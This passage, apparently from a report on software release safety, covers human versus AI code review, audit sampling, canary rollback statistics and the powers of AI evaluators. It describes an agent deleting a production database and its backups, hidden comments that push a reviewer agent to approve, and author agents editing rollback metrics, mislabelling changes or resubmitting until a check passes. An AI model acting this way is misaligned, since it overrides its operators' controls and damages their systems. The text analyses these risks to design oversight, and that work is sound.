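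In their model, an AI reviewer screens code changes first, and human reviewers act on its output instead of reviewing every change independently. The laboratory monitors its agents' sessions similarly. An AI monitor flags suspicious sessions, a second stage discards most of the flags and summarises the rest, and people see a few dozen cases a week. Carlucci and colleagues list it as a hazard when critical information passes only through automated filters before it reaches a person.

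AI screening gives the human reviewer more time per case by showing her only what the AI flagged. A short list of findings could mean that the code is good or that the AI missed most of its faults, and she can't tell which from the list alone. She could check by reading some of the code the AI passed, but that takes up part of the time screening saved.

Carlucci and colleagues also describe a problem they call rationale-anchored review. When an agent submits code with an explanation, a human reviewer who reads the explanation before or alongside the code tends to confirm that the two match instead of judging the code independently. They argue that this happens even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time, so hiring more reviewers wouldn't fix it. In the index example, a description that called the orders table "small" would pass the author agent's mistaken assumption on to the reviewer.

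*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how such an error could spread. If an agent links a pull request to the wrong issue and the pull request's author accepts the link, later agents would misstate the change's purpose in their summaries and might assign reviewers who are skilled in other areas but not competent to judge this change.

Review can also weaken without anyone intending it. In one pattern that Carlucci and colleagues identify, the review rules stay the same while pull requests multiply, exceptions to permissions pile up, and the team removes monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Each decision is reasonable but reduces the margin for error. In another pattern, agents write more and more of the tests and documentation, and reviewers come to judge agents' later work by standards that agents set.

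These failures are hypothetical. Carlucci and colleagues worked from descriptions of how laboratories are supposed to operate and used a language model to suggest some of the patterns. But the first pattern fits what happened at the company He and colleagues studied, where the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

### The case for ending mandatory human review

If human review adds so little under these conditions, a company could stop requiring it. Monperrus (2026) argues for roughly this in *The End of Code Review*, a position paper with no new data. He starts from four aims of review: finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge, and keeping the team aware of what is changing. He argues that agents can now serve all four more cheaply. An agent can consult the full file, the tests and the history of every function in the diff, and write an explanation for the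 team when the change merges. Developers at large organisations, by contrast, spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing code.

He calls having agents write code and people review it a dead end. Agents' errors are hard to see in a plausible diff, so people approve because the tests pass. Faster writing also lengthens the review queue, which makes reviews even more hurried. He would have an independent agent review the code and bring in people only when that agent is unsure or a change crosses a stated risk threshold.

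The argument about capacity is strong, and figures from He and colleagues support it. The claim that reviews of agents' code become rubber stamps is also plausible, but Monperrus's source for it is a 2015 paper about Microsoft, written well before coding agents existed.

He is less convincing on what agents can do. Much of his evidence comes from SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real problems from public software projects. Writing a fix that passes the existing tests is a different skill from noticing a fault in someone else's change. He also describes agents' reviews as deterministic, but the models Jing tested gave the same answer all five times in at most 71% of cases.

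Monperrus proposes catching the faults that one reviewer agent misses by requiring several independent agents to all agree. But in the N-version experiment he published with Ron and Baudry, programs written by different companies' agents often failed exactly the same tests. He also accepts that there is no complete defence against hidden instructions that tell a reviewer agent to approve a change. A person who read such an instruction in a code comment would probably find it suspicious.

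He would still keep people for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code that a named person must answer for, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. The last exception could be very large. Dropping the shop's gift-message column looked like routine cleanup to both agents because the warehouse's query wasn't in any repository. Neither agent would have been unsure, so neither would have called a person. The team could have recognised the change as an exception only if it already knew about the query.

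### What people still add

The usual reasons for keeping human approval are that somebody has to be responsible, somebody has to know the system, and people make different mistakes from models.

Responsibility is a good reason to require human approval only if the other conditions hold. Monperrus acknowledges that legal and organisational rules assume a named decision-maker, and an approval supplies a name. But an engineer with 25 seconds per change can't prevent much, and it would be unfair to blame her for what she missed. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), open-source projects have begun to adopt policies that generally allow AI help but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. Projects with these policies tend to have longer review discussions, though this may be because projects that already cared about review are more likely to adopt them.

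Keeping engineers familiar with the system seems a better reason for human review. When a service fails, somebody has to work out what is wrong, and people learn a system partly by reading changes to it. Monperrus would replace that reading with agents' explanations, pair programming and mentoring. Those could work, but a company under pressure to merge faster may not make time for them. Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial automation argues that people lose skills they no longer practise. Jarmak applies this idea to code review, and notes that doing so is an analogy. If it holds, engineers who stop reading code will gradually lose the skills they need to judge the changes they approve.

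There are already signs of a knowledge gap. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 67.5% of the AI-assisted pull requests in its sample came from contributors who owned none of the code. AI-assisted pull requests from people with little ownership got faster approval and less scrutiny than even those from core members, while the pattern was reversed for human-only pull requests.

For catching errors, the most important argument for human review is that people and AI make different mistakes, but none of these studies measured whether they do. As with two AI models, a person who misses more faults overall can still be the better second reviewer if she misses different ones from the first reviewer. Her advantage probably comes more from knowing things outside the code, such as when a sales promotion starts, than from reading the code differently. If she reads only the agent's explanation and the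 AI's findings, she may lose most of that advantage.

### Fewer, deeper reviews and random audits

A compromise is to have people review a few changes properly instead of approving every one. Suppose a company with 30,000 merges a day has 35 reviewers who each read for six hours a day. At 50 minutes per review, they can examine about 250 changes a day, or 0.8% of the total. The company might assign half of those reviews to changes in its highest risk tiers and half to changes that a program picks at random.

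At Vercel, reviewers raised more security concerns after their workload fell, which suggests that the first half could work. Reviewers have to spend the time saved on reading, though. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a reviewer freed from silent approvals might well have used the time to write more pull requests, because management counted those. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output, and tracking which code people no longer read.

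Random audits do a different job. With 125 a day, the chance of picking any particular bad change is about 0.4%, so they are nearly useless as a gate. But they can show how often bad changes get through. If auditors examine n randomly chosen changes and find no serious fault, the true rate is probably below

3 / (n·p)

where p is the share of serious faults that an auditor would notice. (This is the usual 95% limit for a large sample.) After 24 days the company would have audited 3,000 changes. If its auditors notice 60% of faults and have found none, the rate is probably below 0.17%. At 30,000 merges a day that could still mean 50 bad changes every day. The audit would have ruled out a disaster without showing that the process is safe.

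Audits are better at finding mistakes that agents repeat. If the same fault is in 1,000 merged changes, these auditors have about a 92% chance of catching it at least once, and the team can then search for the rest. Agent sessions that share a model and instructions are likely to repeat the same mistakes. Random selection also covers changes that the classifier rated low-risk, which a targeted review would skip, and it keeps engineers familiar with ordinary code.

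To make the audits independent, an auditor should look at the diff and the live system and write down what could go wrong before reading the agent's description or the AI reviewer's findings. This takes longer but reduces anchoring. The company can estimate p much as it would test an AI reviewer, by adding old faulty changes (in a copy that can't merge) and counting how many the auditors reject. Without that estimate, a clean audit may only mean that tired auditors missed the faults.

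A company can audit the selected changes before deployment if it is willing to hold them back. Otherwise, any fault the audit finds is already in production, and the audit's usefulness depends on how well the team can undo the change.

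## How rollback on regression works and what it cannot undo

The harm a faulty change does in production depends on how many people it reaches and how soon somebody restores the old version. Under rollback on regression, a program monitors the new version and reverses it if a chosen measure gets worse. The policy builds on the canary release, and *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) lists rolling forward, rolling back and alerting a human among its possible outcomes. The best-documented systems use a fixed statistical rule to evaluate the new version. An AI can also do this, but it has problems of its own. A rule works even if nobody has understood the diff, so it appeals to companies whose agents write more than people can read.

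### The policy step by step

The details vary, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. Before the release, choose the metrics, the largest rise in each that the team will tolerate, and the steps by which traffic will move to the new version. Check that going back works.
2. Send a small share of traffic, say 1%, to the new version (the canary) and an equal share to a fresh copy of the old version (the baseline).
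3. Wait until both have handled enough requests, then compare them.
4. Reverse the release if the canary is clearly worse. Continue to a larger share if any rise is clearly within the limit. Otherwise hold, and collect more data or ask a person.
5. Once the new version has all the traffic, keep watching for a set time.

Choosing the limits before a release begins is important because somebody usually wants the release to succeed once it is under way. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that watches updates across Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The system once stopped an update to a service that provides customers with computing capacity. The service's team insisted from experience that the update had not caused the failures, and the release manager asked to bypass the stop. The system stopped the update again in the next group of regions, and the team then found that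 the update was at fault.

Kayenta, a free tool from Google and Netflix, follows these steps closely. Kaul and Phillips explain in *Introducing Kayenta* why the canary needs a new copy of the old version beside it. Servers that have been running for weeks behave differently from ones that have just started, so comparing the canary with the older servers would mix the effects of the change and the restart. Comparing it with yesterday's figures would be worse, because yesterday may have been a Sunday with little traffic.

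Kayenta tests each metric separately and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100, using weights the team sets. A release with a high score continues, one with a low score is rolled back, and one with a marginal score can go to a person. But the combined score can hide a serious fault. If the payment error metric has a tenth of the weight and every other metric passes, a release that stops customers from paying might still score 90.

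The system's owner chooses the metrics in Kayenta. If the agent that wrote a change can edit that choice, it can drop the metric the change would worsen, which gives it some control over whether the change gets rolled back. The metrics and their limits therefore need the same protection as an approval policy.

### How many requests a comparison needs

Let p_b and p_c be the shares of requests that fail in the baseline and the canary, with n requests in each. The observed difference is d = p_c − p_b, and its 95% margin of error is

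m = 1.96·√((p_b(1−p_b) + p_c(1−p_c)) / n)

If δ is the largest rise the team will tolerate, a simple rule is to roll back when d − m > 0, continue when d − m ≤ 0 and d + m < δ, and hold otherwise.

Suppose 1% of requests normally fail and the team will tolerate a rise of up to half a percentage point. After 1,000 requests in each group, 1% have failed in the baseline and 1.5% in the canary. The margin of error is about one point, so the true difference could be anything from a fall of 0.5 points to a rise of 1.5, and the rule holds the release. If the rates are still 1% and 1.5% after 7,700 requests in each group, the margin is 0.35 points. The rise is then between about 0.15 and 0.85 points, and the rule reverses the release.

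A team can also work out in advance how long it will have to wait. To detect a rise from p_b to p_c with 80% power (an 80% chance of noticing a real rise of that size) at 5% significance (a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none), each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)²·(p_b(1−p_b) + p_c(1−p_c)) / (p_c − p_b)²

Detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 1.5% takes about 7,700 canary requests. A service that handles 100 requests a second sends one a second to a 1% canary, so this takes a little over two hours. A rise to 5% needs only about 280 requests, or under five minutes, but a rise to 1.1% needs about 163,000, or nearly two days. With the same 1% canary, a small company with one request a second would wait nine days to detect the rise to 1.5%, so it has to use a larger canary or accept that it will only notice large faults.

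The formula treats requests as independent, which they often aren't. If one customer's program keeps retrying a failed request, that one failure can be counted as hundreds of errors. Most teams should therefore wait longer than the calculated time.

Checking often also raises the number of false alarms. A team that tests the same growing set of data five times, each time at 5% significance, has about a 14% chance of seeing at least one difference that isn't real. Checking many metrics has a similar effect. Stripe (2024), an online payments company, says in its annual letter that it checks each release against 55,000 metrics. At 5% significance, about 2,750 of them would look wrong on a harmless release. Gandalf flags a fault only when a measure deviates from its forecast by more than four standard deviations, which for a bell-shaped measure happens by chance about once in 16,000 checks. Even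 that limit would flag three or four of Stripe's metrics on a harmless release. These figures are rough, because real metrics are neither bell-shaped nor independent, but they show why a rule designed for one metric can't be applied unchanged to 55,000.

### Why most rollbacks may be false alarms

Even a good rule can reverse more good releases than bad ones, because most releases are good. Suppose a company makes 1,000 releases and 20 of them are bad. Its whole set of checks catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly stops 5% of the good ones:

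| | Rolled back | Left live | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad releases | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Good releases | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 rollbacks (27%) are warranted, and two bad releases stay live. A false alarm does little harm if the team can look at the data and try again an hour later. The greater danger is that engineers start overriding rollbacks after seeing nearly three needless ones for every useful one.

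Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would reduce the number of rollbacks to 28, with the same 18 warranted. The alarms would also look more accurate if the code got worse. With 100 bad releases in the 1,000 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, two thirds of the rollbacks would be warranted, but ten bad releases would stay live instead of two. So the share of rollbacks that are warranted doesn't measure how safe the releases are.

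Gandalf shows how accurate such a system can be. It evaluated more than 1,200 regional deployments of the services that manage Azure's resources and raised 39 alarms, two of which were false. Only about 3% of the deployments were bad, so alarms this accurate required a false-alarm rate below 0.2% on the good ones. Gandalf also missed two bad deployments. Li and colleagues report a recall of 99.8%, but recall normally means the share of bad cases caught, which was 37 of 39, or 95%. The 99.8% appears to be the share of Gandalf's approvals that were correct.

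Gandalf's success depends partly on Microsoft engineers, who weight kinds of fault by how much they matter. For instance, an error that nearly always indicates a bug gets a high weight. When Li and colleagues left new kinds of fault at the default weight, recall fell by 73.2%, so the statistics alone would have missed most of the bad deployments.

### Finding the release to blame

A canary comparison works well when only one change is being tested. Azure had more than 300 deployments a day, and about 45% of its clusters received more than one in a day. When errors rise on one of those clusters, rollback also requires working out which release to reverse.

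Gandalf does this by counting. Each fault on a machine counts as a vote against every component that was updated there before the fault, and as a veto for every component updated afterwards, since an update can't cause a fault that came first. The score against a component is

S = Σ wᵢ·log((Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1))

where B is the number of vetoes and Pᵢ is the number of votes within an hour, a day, three days or the whole period so far. The weights wᵢ for these four windows are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Gandalf blames the component with the highest score, provided that at least 80% of the machines with the fault had it during that component's rollout.

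The windows overlap, so faults in the first hour count in all four, with a total weight of 15. Faults that begin on the second or third day count only in the last two, with a total weight of 3. This weighting makes sense because most faults that a release causes show up quickly. However, a slow fault gets a fifth of the score for the same number of affected machines, and it can easily be attributed to a newer release.

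Li and colleagues give the example of a faulty update that deleted an important folder without causing problems at first. Later, a customer's own update failed because it needed the folder, and Gandalf mistakenly identified the customer's update as the cause. Rolling back that update would not have restored the folder, and rolling back the faulty one might not have either.

### The case for relying on recovery

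Supporters of recovery argue that watching a change in production is better than predicting what it will do, because the measurements don't depend on anyone's assumptions about the code. If the author and reviewer agents are both wrong about the size of the orders table, the failed orders will still appear in the error count.

A canary also puts a limit on the harm. If a service handles v requests a second, a share s of them reaches the new version for T seconds, and a fraction a of those fail because of the change, the number of extra failures is

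v·s·T·a

If a service receives 100 requests a second and a new version makes an extra 0.5% of them fail, a canary that takes 1% of traffic for 7,700 seconds causes about 38 extra failures. A full release rolled back after the same time would cause 3,850.

Netflix made this case early. Rapoport describes how the company moved its most critical application from roughly two deployments a month to one a day, with automatic reverts, while availability went up. Sanden (2015), in slides on Netflix's system, adds that people make "squishy" decisions about metrics, such as calling one "wonky", and can't repeat them reliably. Automatic analysis is now routine at Netflix and Google, the two companies behind Kayenta. A speaker in LaunchDarkly's *Performing Automated Canary Analysis Across a Diverse Set of Cloud Platforms* says the vast majority of Google's deployments get it by default.

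Stripe deploys one of its core services about 400 times on a typical day. After the automated tests, a change goes to a mock production environment, where Stripe checks that it can safely release and undo the change. The change then goes to a single machine, and then to 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% of traffic, with pauses between steps. If the measurements look wrong, the system takes the affected machines out of use and sends their traffic to machines running the old version.

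Stripe once asked engineers to watch these charts themselves. *Inside Stripe's Engineering Culture* (Gergely, 2024) reports that the company came to believe automatic releases are more reliable, partly because no impatient engineer is waiting to start the next task. Stripe also deliberately makes it hard to skip the checks.

In February 2024 a faulty change got through all of this and reached 1% of Stripe's most critical traffic. The incident lasted six minutes, and the three worst-affected customers had 39, 15 and 12 payments fail. Stripe called it its biggest incident of the year so far, and the limited damage is a strong argument for rolling out changes in small steps.

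*The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's article, reports second-hand that Stripe released its payments services 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases, while reliability stayed above 99.999%. The article doesn't give the year. The 5,978 releases must also be counted differently from the figure of 400 deployments a day, which would come to about 146,000 a year.

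Stripe never said how many of the 1,100 rollbacks were false alarms, as paddo points out. If the checks catch 90% of bad releases, the total could mean that 16% of releases were bad and the checks wrongly flagged 5% of the good ones, in which case about 850 rollbacks were warranted. It could equally mean that 2% were bad and the checks wrongly flagged 17% of the good ones, in which case only about 110 were warranted. Either way, Stripe's customers seem to have noticed very little, as supporters of recovery would expect.

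Honeycomb's incidents rose from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second, while it merged about 2.5 times as many pull requests. Its stated goal is to keep each failure easy to contain, rather than to hold the number of failures flat. At the second-quarter rate, the average incident would have to do only about 35% as much damage as in 2024 to keep the total harm the same. Honeycomb reports no spectacular failures caused by AI, and credits barriers between components, reviews, feature flags and narrow permissions. It also reports real strain on the teams that handle incidents.

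Recovery still takes people's time, though later. Stripe's staff get an average of 520 calls a day from its monitoring systems. Neither Stripe nor Honeycomb relies on recovery alone. Stripe runs about 1.4 million tests on a change before release, and Honeycomb still reviews its code.

### What stays after a rollback

A rollback restores a program but not the data that the program has already changed. Suppose a new version of an online shop's software stores prices in pence where the old one used pounds. It runs for an hour before errors elsewhere trigger a rollback. The old version then reads a £12.50 order as £1,250, a fault that customers hadn't seen before the rollback.

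Deleted data is a worse problem, because the old version may not start without it. In paddo's example, a feature flag can switch an application back to its old code, but that doesn't help if the old code reads a column that somebody has dropped. The usual way to avoid this in a schema change is to add the new structure first, keep both for a while, and remove the old one only when nobody needs to go back.

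In April 2026 an AI agent deleted a startup's production database. A canary release could not have limited the damage, because a deletion like that affects every customer at once. Rollback needs a copy of the earlier state, and the agent had deleted the backups too. Backups protect a company from its agents only if no credential an agent can reach can delete them, so they belong in a separate account with a separate key. Even then, restoring a backup loses any data written since it was made, such as that day's orders.

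Honeycomb argues that a dropped database is a system design fault, whoever or whatever wrote the code, because somebody failed to build the guardrail. That is fair, but it supports prevention, since even the fastest recovery would not have helped.

Rollback also can't reverse effects outside the company. Nobody can unsend an email to 50,000 customers, and recovering a payment sent to the wrong person takes a second transaction, which the recipient may resist. If an agent commits a password to a public repository, reverting the commit leaves the password in the history, and anyone who copied it still has it. The company has to revoke the password and find out who used it. paddo also lists mobile apps, which a company can't remove from customers' phones, and web content cached on other servers.

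Some harms appear only after monitoring has ended. Li and colleagues describe a fault that appeared more than 32 hours after a deployment, which is why Gandalf also runs a slower analysis over 30 days. Harms from changes to AI products can take even longer to appear. paddo recounts how Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes, including a cut in the model's reasoning effort and an instruction to be less wordy. Anthropic's own tests had shown no regression. The company promised more gradual rollouts, but these will help less if the evidence is complaints that arrive three weeks later, because six hours at 5% of traffic would have shown no problem.

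Rare harms can also go undetected. If a change corrupts one order in 100,000, a canary that handles 7,700 orders has only about a 7% chance of corrupting at least one.

Some harm never appears in the metrics. Both of Gandalf's misses were of this kind, one because the logs were incomplete and the other because the faulty component reported a generic timeout instead of its real error. Deliberate harm is probably the hardest to detect. If an engineer has an agent change the bank account from which a shop pays refunds, the refunds still succeed and no error count rises, so the rule lets the release continue to 100%. Rollback therefore cannot replace separation of duties as a protection against fraud.

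### When the old version is the fault

Returning to an earlier version can itself cause an outage. On 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a widely used AWS database service, went down for nearly three hours, and the effects on other AWS services lasted about fourteen hours. According to paddo, AWS was running two copies of the automation that maintains its DNS records, which translate a service's name into the addresses of its machines. One copy stalled, and the other applied a newer plan. The first then resumed and applied its old plan over the newer one, and the second began its routine cleanup and deleted the record that had just gone live.

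Nobody had ordered a rollback, but the first copy replaced a newer state with an older one, as a rollback does. The old plan was presumably fine when the automation made it, but it had become dangerous because conditions had changed and another program was discarding old plans.

A rollback therefore needs the same check as a forward change. The program should confirm that the current state is the one it expects to replace, and it must do this in the same step as the write, or another copy can act in between. With this check, the stalled copy would have found a newer plan in place and stopped.

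Having a person approve each plan would probably not have prevented the outage, since each plan could look correct on its own. The cleanup program's power to delete a live record deserved scrutiny beforehand. Being able to undo a change also doesn't guarantee a quick recovery. Ten days after the first outage, Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that directs web traffic, failed for eight and a half hours even though it had staged rollout and a saved good configuration. paddo attributes this failure to a dormant bug that was triggered when two versions of the control system handled the same customer settings.

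### Changes that need approval first

A team can rely on recovery for a change if it has a tested way back, if its metrics would show the likely harm while the old version is still available, and if it can live with the harm done in the meantime. A change that fails on any of these needs somebody's independent agreement before it runs:

| Change | What a rollback leaves behind | What needs approval |
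|---|---|---|
| New layout for a help page | Almost nothing | Nothing, if the checks pass |
| Dropping a column | An empty column | The drop itself |
| Mass email or refunds | Messages and payments already sent | The recipients, the text and the amounts |
| Wider access to customer data | Copies that people have already taken | The new permission |
| A new rule for calculating bills | Wrong bills that nobody has disputed | The rule, with worked examples |
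| Automation that deletes old records | Whatever it has deleted | Its power to delete, and the limits on it |

Leaked passwords don't fit in the table because a leak doesn't come with an approval request. A scanner that blocks commits containing passwords is more useful here than an approver.

Somebody also has to decide which row a change belongs to. If the author agent can avoid approval by labelling its own change reversible, it is effectively approving the change itself. Database permissions can remove much of the need for judgement by preventing the agent's account from dropping a column or emptying a table.

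Teams can keep the number of approvals small by separating the irreversible step from the rest. When an agent wants to remove the gift-message column from a shop's database, it could first rename the column and wait a month. If a forgotten warehouse query still needs the column, packing slips will fail within a day, someone will complain, and the agent can restore the old name in seconds. The person who approves deleting the column then has a month of evidence about whether anything still uses it, although a month is too short to reliably catch a report that the accountants run once a year.

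## What happens when an AI decides whether to roll back

A fixed rule checks only the metrics someone chose for it. An AI can also read the logs, the support tickets and the diff, so it may notice that customers are complaining about wrong delivery dates while every error count looks normal. That is a good reason to involve an AI in deciding whether a release stays live. If the AI shares the mistakes of the agent that wrote the change, the danger depends on what the AI is allowed to do.

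### Trigger, veto and control of the limits

An AI evaluator can have three powers. A trigger lets it start a rollback that the fixed rule doesn't require. A veto lets it stop or delay one that the rule requires. Control of the limits lets it change which metrics count, how far they may worsen, or which older version the new one has to match.

Suppose the rule and the AI each catch 80% of regressions, and their misses are unrelated. If either can trigger a rollback, a regression stays live only when both miss it, so they catch 1 − 0.2·0.2, or 96%. If the AI can veto a rollback, both must catch the regression, so they catch only 0.8·0.8, or 64%.

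False alarms move the other way. If each wrongly flags 5% of good releases, again independently, they reverse 9.75% of good releases when either is enough but only 0.25% when both must agree. For 1,000 releases, 20 of them bad, this gives:

| Who decides | Bad releases reversed | Good releases reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 16 of 20 | 49 of 980 |
| Rule or AI (trigger) | 19 of 20 | 96 of 980 |
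| Rule and AI (veto) | 13 of 20 | 2 of 980 |

Compared with the rule alone, the trigger catches about three more bad releases and causes about 47 more needless rollbacks. The veto catches fewer bad releases but also causes fewer needless rollbacks. On these figures, a team should prefer the trigger if leaving one bad release live does more harm than about 15 needless rollbacks, and the veto if it does less. A needless rollback usually causes little more than a delay, so the trigger will usually be the better choice, but these figures alone don't rule out a veto.

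### Why a veto needs stricter separation

Those figures assume that the AI's misses are unrelated to the author's. If both run on the same model, the AI may miss, say, 60% of the author agent's mistakes instead of 20%. The rule doesn't have this problem, because failed orders raise the error count even if both agents are wrong about the size of the orders table. Together, the rule and the AI still catch 88% of those mistakes if the AI can trigger a rollback, but only 32% if it can veto one. If the AI missed all of the author agent's mistakes, the figures would be 80% and zero.

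An AI that can veto rollbacks can block every one the rule would make, while an AI that can only trigger extra rollbacks can't block any. Someone who manipulates an AI with a veto can therefore keep a release live while customers' payments fail. If the AI can only trigger rollbacks, the manipulator can cause needless ones, which are annoying and occasionally dangerous.

Vetoing a rollback is in effect a second approval, because it keeps a change in production despite evidence against it. If the author agent holds the veto, or writes the instructions for the session that does, it is approving its own change. An AI with a veto therefore needs an account and instructions that the author agent doesn't control, and some evidence that it catches the author agent's mistakes. An AI that can only trigger a rollback needs fewer safeguards, and even the author agent can usefully ask to withdraw its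 own release.

### Vetoes that nobody meant to grant

Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* recommends using a script, with no model involved, to watch one metric, such as server errors after a deployment. If the metric strays one standard deviation from its recent average, the script only logs it. At two standard deviations, the script starts Claude with read-only access to diagnose the problem. At three, Claude may only open a pull request or start a procedure that people approved in advance, such as a rollback.

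Keeping the model out of detection is sensible, but the script can only raise the alarm. Claude must then choose to reverse the release, so until a person steps in, it can block the rollback by doing nothing. A team could avoid this by having the script start the rollback at three standard deviations and asking Claude for a diagnosis afterwards. Some of those rollbacks would be unnecessary because another company's failure, not the new release, had caused the errors.

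The playbook is stricter about access. Agent jobs have no production credentials by default, rollback is a tool with separate limits for each environment, and a named release manager must authorise every production deployment. This is Anthropic's recommended set-up, so it isn't evidence of what permissions customers grant.

The order of two checks can also block an automatic rollback. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes a release system in which a language model recommends whether to continue or roll back and gives a confidence level. The paper's sample program sends the decision to a person if the confidence is too low, before it checks whether the new version has broken a hard limit. A high-confidence recommendation can't override the limit, which is right. But if the confidence is too low, or the call to the model fails, a version that has already broken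 the limit stays live until somebody answers. Checking the limit first would fix this.

Baqar and colleagues also let an agent gain authority as its record improves. It may roll back canaries serving up to 20% of traffic once people have agreed with 90% of 50 proposed actions, and it gets full authority to act after a 95% success rate over 100 deployments with no policy violations. But if 2% of releases are bad, an agent that never rolled anything back would be right about 98 times in 100, so such a record is very weak evidence of how many regressions the agent misses. Their case study can't establish that number either, because its results are partly simulated.

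### Moving the limits

An AI that can't veto a rollback can still prevent one by raising the limit that triggers it ahead of time. Control of the limits has the broadest effect of the three powers because one edit affects every later release, as with an edit to an approval policy.

Baqar and colleagues' design includes a rule engine that adjusts its constraints according to how busy the system is. If the engine loosens them as load rises, it will allow more failures when the most customers are using the system. Some regressions also increase load, because programs retry failed requests, so a regression could loosen the limit meant to catch it.

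Small regressions can accumulate without triggering a rollback if each release is compared only with the one before. If a team tolerates a rise of half a percentage point in failed requests per release, ten releases that each add 0.4 points would take the failure rate from 1% to 5%. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that modify themselves. A new version must beat the current one on at least one main objective. It must also stay within a set margin of a reference version on everything the team wants to protect, and that reference doesn't change with each update. Replacing the reference requires a separate test against the old one, so the total permitted loss stays known.

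The sample settings in Anthropic's playbook use a rolling 30-day average, so a fault that lasts a month becomes part of the average and stops looking unusual. The playbook recommends extra statistical rules for slow drift, which should help. But it also adjusts the limits when engineers dismiss alarms, to reduce noise. Engineers are more likely to complain about false alarms than missed ones, so these adjustments could make the alarms less sensitive.

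### Explanations, security fixes and loops

An author agent might write in its pull request that pages will load slowly for an hour while a cache fills. That may well be true, but an AI evaluator that reads it may excuse a slowdown that has another cause. Carlucci and colleagues' point about reviewers who check whether code matches its explanation applies here. To guard against this, the team can turn the explanation into a limit before the release, such as "up to 20% slower until noon", and have the evaluator judge the metrics before it reads the description.

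The evaluator can also roll back a security fix that is working. Suppose attackers have been reading other customers' orders through a page that fails to check who is asking, and a new version starts refusing those requests. The refusals count as errors, so the evaluator restores the old version and reopens the hole. An attacker who understood the system could provoke the rollback by sending more unauthorized requests.

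The best argument for letting an AI veto a rollback is that it can recognize when a change is a security fix, which a simple error count doesn't show. But if the agent that wrote the change can block a rollback by calling the change a security fix, that agent has a veto too. The security team should set the label before release and specify what happens if errors rise. Closing the affected page may be safer than restoring the old version.

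Two agents can also undo each other's work. An evaluator rolls back a release, then a deployment agent detects that production is behind the main branch and deploys the same release again. Each is following its instructions, as the agents did in the Claude Code team's 50 rounds of review. In production, though, every round exposes customers to the fault and gives the bad change another chance to pass.

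### Five attempts at the same gate

If an evaluator misses a bad change with probability q on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that the change passes at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k

With q at 10%:

| Attempts | Chance that the bad change passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

An evaluator that catches 90% of bad changes lets 41% through if an agent can submit each one up to five times. The agent might exploit this unintentionally, for example by renaming a variable, believing it has fixed the problem, and resubmitting.

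The 41% figure assumes that each verdict is independent, which is the worst case. If the evaluator always gives the same verdict on the same change, retrying makes no difference and the figure stays at 10%. But the models in Jing's experiment often changed their answers between identical runs, and even a fixed rule is applied to different traffic each time, so the true figure is probably between 10% and 41%.

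To keep the overall chance of missing a bad change at 10% across five independent attempts, the evaluator could miss only about 2% on each. Lonkar's method divides the permitted error in this way among all the candidates it will test, and requires fresh test cases for each one. Once an agent has seen the results and altered its change, the old cases are no longer a reliable test, because the agent may have fitted the change to them.

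A cap on retries is easier to adopt. With two attempts allowed, the chance falls to 19%, and a person looks at anything that fails twice. The cap has to apply to the underlying task. An agent could get around a cap on the pull request by opening another one, and an extra space would reset the count if the cap applied to the file's fingerprint.

### How well agents handle live failures

Few published tests measure rollback decisions directly. The closest ones break a running system and ask an agent to find and repair the fault. AIOpsLab and ITBench, both from 2025, are the best-known early examples. AIOpsLab accepts a repair if every service is running afterwards, and ITBench accepts one if the alert clears. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a script that keeps restarting parts of the system can pass eight of 18 ITBench repair problems without fixing anything. An AI that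 treats a cleared alert as proof of recovery could likewise decide not to roll back a release that is still faulty.

Clark and colleagues built a set of 90 problems, 34 of them taken from those two benchmarks. Agents repaired between 40% and 79% of the faults, depending on the agent, the model and whether harmless, unrelated disturbances were present. Without disturbances, Stratus, a specialised research agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, repaired 83% of the older problems but only 59% of the 13 most novel ones. Disturbances lowered the rate of correct diagnosis for every agent. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, and in several cases they found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it.

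Agents' repairs worked 68–89% of the time when the diagnosis was right and still worked 22–62% of the time when it was wrong. This is encouraging for rollback, which can restore a service before anybody understands the fault. But an agent that blames the wrong release may later put the faulty one back.

A second AI judge may not catch the first one's mistakes. Clark and colleagues had models and a human expert mark 100 diagnoses as correct or incorrect. Kimi K2.5 agreed with the expert on 88 and GPT-5.4 on 85, but the two models agreed with each other on 97. These numbers imply that GPT-5.4 disagreed with the expert in all 12 cases where Kimi did, although different companies made the models. A team that already had one model's verdict would have learned almost nothing from the other's agreement.

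In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested agents under much heavier pressure, with about 60 overlapping faults in an hour. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100. A fixed table of responses that used no AI came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. The models were fairly cheap, and the schedule was far harsher than a normal hour of operations, so the results are better evidence about overload than about ordinary releases.

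In two of the runs, the right response to the fault was to roll back. In one, the agent rolled back three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered. In the other, Claude Code, running on Kimi K2.5, identified the affected service but tried two configuration changes and a patch first, so its rollback came too late to count as a success. An agent that can choose among many remedies may therefore be slower than a rule that can apply only one.

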